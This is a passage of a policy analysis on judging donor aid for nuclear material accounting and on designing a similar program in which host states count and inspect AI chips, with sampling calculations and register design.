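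The IAEA checks a country's nuclear material accounting whether or not a donor has helped the country, and an American or Swedish program can't influence the result. Few kinds of aid have such a check. A donor that trains tax officials, for example, can't usually rely on an international body to audit a sample of their work every year. The check is somewhat less independent for COMPASS, because the IAEA runs that program itself.

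A donor could learn a lot from five measures:

| Measure | What it helps to show | Who has the data | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that arrive on time | Whether the office functions all year | The authority and the IAEA | Confidential unless the state releases it |
| Corrections, divided by who found the error | Whether the authority checks operators' figures | The authority and the IAEA | Confidential unless the state releases it |
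| Discrepancies at inspection | Whether the records match the material | The IAEA, which informs the state | Confidential unless the state releases it |
| Trained deputies who can prepare a report alone | Whether the system would survive a resignation | The authority | The state can publish it |
| Domestic share of the budget, and the amount | Whether the system would survive the donor's departure | The authority and the finance ministry | The state can publish it |

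Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because the donor could ask the country to promise in the original agreement, before any money is spent, that it will share its results. The donor would need only totals, such as 22 of 24 reports submitted on time, which don't reveal where any uranium is. A government might have a good reason to refuse, but the donor would then know in advance that it could not judge whether the aid worked.

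The IAEA could also publish totals for groups of countries. In its detailed report for 2019, it already counted states with late declarations or weak authorities without naming most of them. A similar count for the 11 countries that have taken part in COMPASS would be a better measure of the program than the number of workshops.

These measures work badly for a state with almost no nuclear material, because it may have nothing to report for years. A donor could instead check whether someone there answers the IAEA's messages, and whether a second person knows how to do it.

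### A scorecard for an invented state

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a state has one research reactor and one fuel laboratory. A donor spends three years training the state's officials and improving its software, then compares the two years before the program with the two years after it.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on time | 14 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Errors in reports that the IAEA found first | 6 | 2 |
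| Errors that the authority found and corrected itself | 1 | 7 |
| Items that did not match the records at inspection | 4 of 200 | 3 of 60 |
| Officials who can prepare a report alone | 1 | 3 |
| State's share of accounting costs | 30% (last year of aid) | 100% |

The donor would probably call this a success, and it may be one. But several of the rows could mislead.

The authority now catches mistakes that the IAEA used to catch, and some corrections may be for old mistakes that nobody had noticed, so the rise in total corrections from seven to nine doesn't necessarily mean that quality declined. A donor that rewarded a low number of corrections would encourage officials to keep quiet about errors. Rewarding punctuality alone would encourage them to skip the checks, since that is the easiest way to send a report on time.

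The number of mismatched items fell from four to three, but the rate rose from 2% to 5% because inspectors checked fewer items. Neither change is strong evidence that the accounting got better or worse. If the true rate were still 2% and errors were independent, inspectors who checked 60 items would find three or more mismatches about 12% of the time. With numbers this small, the donor should read the explanation for each mismatch, because a container nobody can find is more serious than a label that fell off.

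The last row is the most misleading. Suppose the accounts cost $200,000 in the final year of aid, and the state paid 30%, or $60,000. If the state cuts the budget to $50,000 after the donor leaves and pays all of it, its share rises to 100% while its spending falls by a sixth. The donor therefore needs to know the amount as well as the share.

The aid may have contributed little even to the improvement in punctuality, from 58% to 92%. The IAEA might have introduced an easier way to file reports in the same years, for example, and similar states without aid might have gone from 60% to 80%. Those states would have improved by 20 percentage points, so the aid would account for at most about 13 of the aided state's roughly 33 points, and only if the states were alike in other ways.

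### The state's own reasons to improve

States that receive aid are often the ones that want to improve. Latvia, for example, was trying to join the EU while it received Swedish help. A country that plans a power reactor will need to report to the IAEA anyway, and may hire more staff with or without a foreign adviser. Its accounts could improve during an aid program even if the program contributed very little.

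The way donors choose partners makes this harder to judge. The EU fund gives priority to the EU's neighbors and to countries that hope to join, so many recipients have a strong reason of their own to adopt EU rules. COMPASS takes countries that apply. Choosing willing partners is sensible, since an unwilling authority will waste the help, but it makes almost any program look more effective than it is.

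A state's worst year may have a temporary cause, such as the illness of its only trained official. If a donor steps in after that year, the next year will probably be better even without the aid. Comparing several years before the aid with several years after it reduces this problem.

A fairer test would compare countries that all wanted the aid. If more countries applied to COMPASS than it could take, the IAEA could compare those it accepted with equally ready applicants that had to wait for the next round. Choosing among them at random would make the comparison fairer still. But COMPASS accepts about four countries at a time, so the IAEA would need several rounds to learn much, and some governments would object to a lottery.

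A donor can also compare parts of one country's system. Suppose the aid covered reporting but not measurement. If the plant's reports improved and its measurements did not, the aid is a likely cause. If both improved equally, the government's own effort is the better explanation. This comparison doesn't require a second country or random assignment of aid, but it isn't proof, because measurement may take longer to improve.

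Progress can also come from both aid and the state's own ambition, as it seems to have done in Latvia. For a willing state, the donor should therefore try to find out how much sooner or more cheaply the state reached its goal because of the aid. The donor could ask officials at the start what they would do without the aid and when, and write down the answers, because people are less reliable when they try to reconstruct this five years later.

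### Benefits that are hard to count

Supporters of this kind of aid can argue that such measures leave out its main benefits. Years of joint work build relationships, advisers may notice trouble early, and nobody can observe any thefts the aid prevented.

Relationships matter, as Sweden's early contacts in Russia suggest, and a donor can check whether anyone uses them. It could record how often the partner calls for advice and whether officials mention problems before inspectors find them. A good relationship with one official may not carry over to the successor, and Sweden's in Latvia did not.

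The Iranian contracts are harder to judge. The EU and Iran kept talking, but the talks did not get inspectors the access they needed. The contacts may have improved reactor safety or prevented something worse. Still, the EU should weigh €11.6 million for diplomacy against other diplomatic projects and not count it as evidence that safeguards aid works.

The claim about early warning is plausible, because an adviser who returns every few months may notice unpaid staff or a broken seal long before the annual inspection. A program could test the claim by recording the date its advisers reported each problem and comparing it with the date inspectors raised it. It could publish the number of problems without the details. If advisers almost never noticed problems first, early warning would be a weak reason to keep paying for visits.

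Prevention is the best of the three arguments. World Nuclear News' *EC needs strategy in efforts to improve global nuclear safety, say auditors* quotes Marek Opioła, who led the EU audit, as saying that in nuclear safety "prevention is infinitely better than cure." But when no theft occurs, it is hard to tell successful prevention from good luck. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a serious theft in a state is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that good accounts halve it. Over ten years in 20 states, the chance of seeing no theft at all is about 82% without the aid and 90% with it. A decade without thefts would therefore be only slight evidence that the aid had helped.

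It would be unfair to require a program to prove that it stopped a theft. But ten years without a known theft don't show that the program worked, because a useless one could have the same record. Since donors can't observe whether the aid prevented a theft, they have to judge it by the earlier steps in the chain, and for nuclear accounting the IAEA already collects much of that evidence. If a state's reports still arrive late and full of errors after the aid, the aid probably hasn't made a theft any easier to notice.

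## What a program for compute accounting would need

AI chips have no inspectorate like the IAEA, so a donor that helped a country count its chips would also have to arrange for someone to check the count.

Compute accounting means keeping verified records of how many advanced AI chips are in a country, where they are and who owns them. Governments might want these records to enforce export controls or, later, to check compliance with an international agreement on AI. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, explains that chips are practical to monitor because developers of the most capable AI need enormous amounts of computing power, and the hardware sits in large data centers, which are easier to watch than data or algorithms.

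### How chips differ from uranium

Chips are easier to count than uranium because they are separate items with serial numbers, whereas some uranium sticks to a plant's pipes. A site can therefore account for its chips by item counting, as a reactor does for its fuel assemblies, with no measurement error.

But chips don't stay in place for long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where about 0.45% a year failed and needed replacing. At that rate, a site with 30,000 chips would replace about 135 a year, not counting upgrades to newer models. The rate elsewhere could be quite different, since the estimate rests on only about five replacements a year at one center. Each replacement gives a dishonest employee a chance to record a working chip as scrap and sell it.

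Chips also differ from uranium because people can use them from another continent, so even a perfect count would not show who was using them or for what. Until November 2026, US export controls largely did not restrict this remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, took the position in 2009 that they did not cover selling computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

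The host state may not own any of the chips. One company may own the building, another the chips, and a third, based abroad, may rent them. Large American and Chinese technology companies have pledged billions of dollars of investment in Southeast Asia, as Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*. Malaysia alone attracted RM123.5 billion in data center and cloud computing investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *Sudden chill amid a boom*. Unlike foreign cloud companies, the nuclear plants that Sweden helped in the 1990s mostly belonged to the state, and their operators were used to sending figures to a ministry.

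### No treaty duty and no inspectorate

As of December 2026, no treaty appears to require states to account for AI chips, and no international body has the right to inspect them. Two government initiatives from November 2026 touch on the subject, but neither requires a host state to count the chips.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that the supplier knows will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores 15,824, so the threshold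 equals about 758 H100s. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

These duties fall on companies. Malaysia's trade minister said data center operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that Singapore's government was going through the details with US authorities. The rule makes good records more useful in these countries, because an operator now has to know which customers have a Chinese parent company and how much computing power they use.

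Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. A statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), lists its four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use for good purposes. None of them mentions chips. Even without chips, the compact may be hard to agree because it needs the support of the United States and China, as Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI*.

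Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates AI models. This seems to be the closest any government has come to offering aid to host states. But the offer is meant to help make frontier models safe, and experts in testing models may know little about auditing a warehouse.

### Proposals for chip registers

The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give each state 120 days to send an international body a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.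 Broken chips would stay on the register until the body certified their destruction. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

Other proposals differ mainly in who would keep the register. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chip manufacturers report production and sales to an international body, and that inspectors compare these reports with factory logs, customs papers and purchase records. *OHGOOD*, a proposal on an internet forum, would have a non-profit organization keep the register. Starting with manufacturers would appeal to a weak regulator because it would receive a list of what should be in the country instead of having to compile one.

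Researchers are fairly optimistic that the checks can be done. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if a state let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that checking compliance with rules on AI development in data centers appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. Both assume that someone in the host country can provide an inventory and let inspectors in. Aid would have to supply that capacity in countries that lack it.

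### A legal duty to report

If a host state has a few large data centers but no office that counts chips, a donor's first task would be to help the state require operators to report. In nuclear aid, Swedish advisers recommended requiring a license for every nuclear activity, and Malaysia's regulator added conditions to licenses. A host state could similarly add a reporting duty to the permits data centers need for construction or a large power connection.

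Such permits might be strong enough, but this is conjecture. A permit for electricity or fire safety may not give the state the power to demand a list of equipment, so local lawyers would have to check. If it doesn't, the state needs a short law that leaves the details to regulations, which officials can change when new chips come out.

The building's operator should bear the duty, even if someone else owns the chips, because the operator is in the country and controls access to the building. Some operators already keep suitable records for the United States. As of September 2026, data centers with a special BIS authorization, called Data Center Validated End Users, had to maintain inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald. These operators could give the host state much of the same information at little extra cost.

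The law also needs a threshold. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would cover equipment worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, and a new office would struggle to find everyone who owned that much. It could begin with sites above the US figure of about 758 H100s, counting linked sites together so that an owner can't avoid the duty by splitting chips between them.

Smaller holders should still send a one-page declaration once a year. The lesson comes from the IAEA's original small quantities protocol, which excused states even from a first report and was slow to correct.

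### The office in charge

One office should receive the reports and have the power to question them. Sweden suspended its aid to Russia when a regulator and a ministry were competing for the same job. IAEA reviewers also ask whether a safeguards authority is independent of the bodies that promote nuclear power. The same concern is a reason not to give responsibility for chips to the agency that attracts data center investment, since its officials would have to tell a minister when a new billion-dollar site can't account for its equipment.

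The job could go instead to customs, which already handles import papers, or to a telecommunications regulator, which may have engineers and the right to enter buildings. Customs seems the better choice for a country that imports all its chips, provided its officers can also visit a site months after the shipment has cleared. A unit of three or four people might be enough for a handful of sites, though no program has tested this.

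Before paying for anything else, the donor should get the government to name in writing the office that will receive the figures. In Kazakhstan and Ukraine, accounting software arrived before a modern law and still worked for a while, probably because everyone knew who was supposed to receive the figures.

### What the register should contain

The draft treaty asks for the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and for the connections between them. A national register needs a few more details, because the office also has to know whom to call. An entry might look like this, with invented data:

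| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model and serial number | H100, number 004417 | Identifies the chip |
| Place | Hall 2, rack 14, server 3 | Lets an inspector find it |
| Site operator | Company A | Shows who has to report |
| Owner and parent company | Company B, owned by Company C abroad | Shows who can explain a sale or transfer |
| Arrival | 3 March 2027, with the import document number | Allows comparison with the exporter's records |
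| Status | Working, spare, away for repair or destroyed | Makes it harder to sell a working chip as scrap |
| Last check | 12 June 2027, by a state inspector | Shows which chips nobody has checked |

Individual serial numbers, unlike a site's total, would let inspectors pick entries from a ledger and look for the objects, as they do in nuclear item counting. The arrival record is based on the IAEA's practice of comparing a state's report with the exporting state's.

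Reporting changes every 90 days would be a reasonable start. At the replacement rate in the American study, a site with 30,000 chips would have about 34 replacements to report each quarter, which one person could check. Nuclear plants report changes monthly, but a new office is more likely to read four reports a year than twelve. If chips move more often than expected, the office can ask for more frequent reports.

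The first register should leave out what the chips are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers registers in which data centers list their workloads in broad terms, and warns that an operator could split one large workload to look like several. Such a list would give weak assurance and reveal a lot about customers. A host state may eventually need to know who rents large amounts of computing power, but that is a separate task that should wait until the office responsible can count the chips.

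### Software

The software can be simple. Latvia's nuclear accounting software cost Sweden about €47,000 around 1999, and a list of 100,000 chips is small for a modern database. Data centers already use software to track their equipment, so the office mainly needs a standard file format for exporting those records. Typing serial numbers by hand would introduce errors into a count that should be exact.

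Most of the Swedish programs in Kazakhstan were obsolete within five years. AI hardware changes faster than nuclear fuel, so the donor should set aside money at the start for a second version of the software and make sure the state can move its data to another supplier's system.

The program should spend more on security than on convenience. A list of expensive chips and the exact racks that hold them would be useful to thieves and foreign spies. The office could keep the full register on a computer with no internet connection and send only totals elsewhere. It is unclear whether a small regulator could protect the data this way for years, and a donor should hire someone to try to break in before any operator hands over a real list.

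### Training and deputies

The donor should train at least three people, and each should prepare a report regularly. Latvia had trouble with its accounting when the only official who knew the software died.

If 20% of officials left each year, as in the earlier example of a nuclear office, a program that trained two officials would have about a one-in-three chance of losing both in the same year at least once in ten years. With three officials, the chance of losing them all in the same year would fall to about 8%. But people who understand AI hardware can probably earn much more at a data center than in a ministry, so turnover may be higher. If 30% left each year, the chance of losing all three would be about 24%. The nuclear record supports training deputies, but these rates are invented, and a donor should ask what local data centers pay before deciding how many people to train.

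The course could be short. Officials need to know how to read a rack plan, find a serial number, check an import document against the register and recognize a replaced label. They also need to know what to do when an operator refuses to open a door. The country's own lawyers should teach that part, because it depends on the country's law.

### Practice inspections

Bangladesh's regulator rehearsed an inspection at the country's new nuclear power plant before the reactors started. An office that accounts for AI chips could do the same at a data center that agrees to take part, and a donor could test the trainees by hiding problems for them to find.

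The problems should be realistic. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, the scheme used non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already left. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection.

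An inspector who read only the stickers would have accepted the replicas as real. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company send its representatives' names and credentials in advance and that inspectors check them on arrival. Inspectors should also confirm that the equipment runs and look for tampered labels. They also suggest a stronger test, in which an advanced AI chip is switched on and uses its unique cryptographic key to prove its identity. *OHGOOD* similarly proposes identifiers that are hard to remove or forge.

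For the practice inspection, the donor and the operator could swap ten working units for replicas and see how many the trainees catch. The result would also help determine how many chips to check in a real inspection.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors rarely need to look at every chip. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site declares 30,000 chips and inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing if 300 of them are missing. The IAEA uses a formula of this kind to decide how many items to sample:

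n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

- n is the number of chips to check.
- N is the number declared, here 30,000.
- d is the number of missing chips the inspectors want to be able to detect, here 300.
- β is the chance they accept of finding none of the missing chips, here 5%, or 0.05.

30,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/300)) ≈ 298

Each missing chip has an n/N chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all 300 is roughly (1 − n/N)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the formula. The formula slightly overestimates the number of checks needed because it treats the 300 chances as independent. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, show that for nuclear safeguards the exact method needs at most three fewer checks. Here the exact method gives a sample of 297.

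The answer depends heavily on how small a loss the inspectors want to catch. The figures in the table are for H100s, assuming each check takes five minutes and two people work eight hours a day.

| Missing chips to detect | Chips to check | Time for two people |
|---|---|---|
| 16, the limit for unmonitored clusters in the draft treaty | 5,123 | 27 days |
| 300, or 1% of the site | 298 | A day and a half |
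| 758, roughly the US threshold | 118 | 5 hours |

For plutonium, the IAEA can plan its checks around the amount needed for one weapon. Nobody has agreed on a similar figure for chips. Choosing one is partly a political decision, and a regulator with little money may have to accept a figure of 300 chips because it can't spend the 27 days at each site that a smaller figure would require.

The calculation also assumes that an inspector who selects a missing chip always notices that it is missing. This assumption fails if replicas have been put in place of the missing chips. If inspectors recognized only half of the replicas, 298 checks would give about a 78% chance of finding the problem, and they would need about 600 checks to get back to 95%. If inspectors could not recognize any of the replicas, no sample would be large enough.

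The ten replicas hidden in the practice inspection would give a rough estimate of the share inspectors would notice. If trainees found eight, the office might assume a rate of 80% and plan 373 checks. But a team that notices only half of replicas on average would still find eight or more of the ten about 5% of the time, so the office should repeat the exercise.

Inspectors also have to spread the sample across many servers. If a server holds eight chips, the site has 3,750 servers. Checking one chip in each of 298 servers takes longer than checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers (304 chips), but it is a much better test. If someone had removed 38 whole servers, the 38-server sample would have only about a one-in-three chance of including one of them. The inspectors should draw the random numbers themselves after they arrive, so the operator can't prepare the selected racks in advance.

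Inspectors should also choose some chips from the racks and look for their entries in the register, as nuclear inspectors do with containers at a fuel plant, because a sample drawn from the register can't reveal chips that were never in it.

### Handing over the office

Equipment would be a small part of the cost, since inspectors mostly need scanners, cameras and a secure computer. Salaries would be a larger part, and they continue after the donor leaves. The American experience in Russia suggests that the recipient should start paying a share early, while the donor can still respond if the recipient doesn't pay.

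A fee on chips could pay for the office. As a hypothetical example, an office that costs $600,000 a year in a country with 120,000 chips could charge $5 per chip each year. An H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, so the annual fee would be less than 0.02% of its price. One expert on Russia thought that nuclear sites with their own income were better able to keep up their security, which is some support for giving the office its own income. It is harder to predict whether a government competing for data centers would impose even a small fee. The money should go through the national budget, because an office paid directly by a few large operators might hesitate to offend them.

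The rest of the handover can follow the procedure for nuclear equipment, including a visit a year after the last payment. On that visit, the donor could watch someone prepare a report and carry out a short inspection.

### Checks from outside

The lack of anything like IAEA inspections is probably the biggest gap in any plan to account for chips. Without outside checks, an operator could copy the same list into every report for years and the register would still look complete.

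The exporting country could provide one check. License applications and export filings give BIS quantities and customers, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these records show what companies have shipped over time, not what is at a site today. If BIS sent a host state its figures for shipments there, the office could ask each operator to account for any difference between those figures and what is on site. This aid would be cheap and useful, and nearly any exporter willing to share the data could provide it.

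Officials from a neighboring country could also review the office every two or three years, much as IAEA teams review accounting systems, and repeat a sample of its inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that regional groups in Southeast Asia could coordinate inspections and verify local reports. Reviewers from a country with similar data centers would know how operators might cheat, but governments that compete for the same investors might be lenient with each other or seek more information than the review requires. Accredited private auditors are another option, but BIS has not yet set up a system to accredit them.

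Remote location checks may eventually replace some visits. A trusted server at a known place sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be much more than 200 km away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Someone could still interfere with the timing or take over a server, and the method doesn't work while chips are in a box. Nvidia is developing a version, and a bill to require location checks on exported chips passed a US House committee unanimously in March 2026.

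An inspector could also ask an operator to send in a few randomly chosen chips within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald suggest delivery to a US embassy or trade office. A host government would probably accept this more readily if the chips went to its own regulator, with a foreign observer present.

All these checks start from chips that somebody has declared or exported. The IAEA's early inspections focused on declared sites and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. A chip office should therefore compare its register with large electricity connections and customs records. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones could escape notice, so the host state's knowledge of local buildings and power use might matter most for finding them.

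### Donors that sell the chips

The United States is an obvious donor because it has the export records and the strongest interest in preventing smuggling. It also wants to sell chips. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said the country was committed to promoting the "global adoption of American technology" while protecting national security. Another part of the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program in March 2026, according to Fudan University. An adviser paid by such a donor might overlook problems at a good customer, or learn which sites were buying from a competitor.

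Nuclear aid has the same conflict. INSEP now works partly to support American nuclear exports, and its partners have still received help with their accounts. But the IAEA independently checks the results, which limits how much a donor could bend the advice to suit its exporters, and a chip program has no comparable check.

It would therefore be better for several donors to pay into a common fund and for at least some of the advisers to come from countries that don't sell AI chips. American experts wouldn't need to see the register to explain how to recognize an H100. This arrangement would be slower than a bilateral program, and the United States might prefer to spend its money where it has more control. In that case, the host state could still accept American training and ask others to do the reviews.

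### Host states that see surveillance

A government might suspect that a foreign-funded register was a way to spy on its companies and their customers. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes Southeast Asian countries as having to choose between American and Chinese technology while preventing the illegal diversion of chips. A register that the US government could read might drive away Chinese customers from a country that wants investment from both sides.

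This worry is reasonable, and promises won't remove it. The host state should own the register, employ the inspectors and decide who sees individual entries. The donor would receive only totals, such as the number of on-time reports and the number of chips that inspectors looked for and found. This limits what the donor can learn, but donors to nuclear programs can't see confidential IAEA reports either. A host state unwilling to share even the totals would be a poor candidate for aid.

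The state may also want a register for its own reasons. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) reports that experts interviewed after the US rule came out saw a chance for the region to toughen its oversight. BIS named five countries partly because of the risk of diversion, and a government with a reliable register could answer that concern with evidence. The United States could make the aid more attractive by offering faster licenses to buyers in countries whose registers pass an outside review. This would also give officials a reason to hide missing chips, so the reviewers would need to check a sample of chips themselves.

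### Aid before there is a duty

The nuclear record most supports the objection that such aid would come too early. Most countries that received accounting aid had a safeguards agreement or expected to sign one, and Latvia also wanted to join the EU. Countries with vague duties, such as those under Resolution 1540, often made vague requests for help. The EU's network of CBRN centers relied on voluntary planning, and after seven years most of its partner countries had no action plan. An office with no clear duty or incentive to count chips could easily lose its staff and budget after the donor leaves.

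On the other hand, waiting for a treaty could leave too little time. The draft treaty gives states 120 days to produce a first register. In the IAEA's COMPASS program, Bolivia's initial review took place 14 months after the cycle began. A country that had to pass a law, set up an office and train inspectors would almost certainly miss the treaty's deadline, and its first register might be little more than a copy of what operators chose to report.

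A small pilot seems the best compromise. A donor could work with two or three willing host states for three years and pay for the legal work, a simple register, training and practice inspections. Together, these would probably cost much less than a worldwide network of location servers. If none of the states had made reporting compulsory by the end of the second year, the donor should stop.
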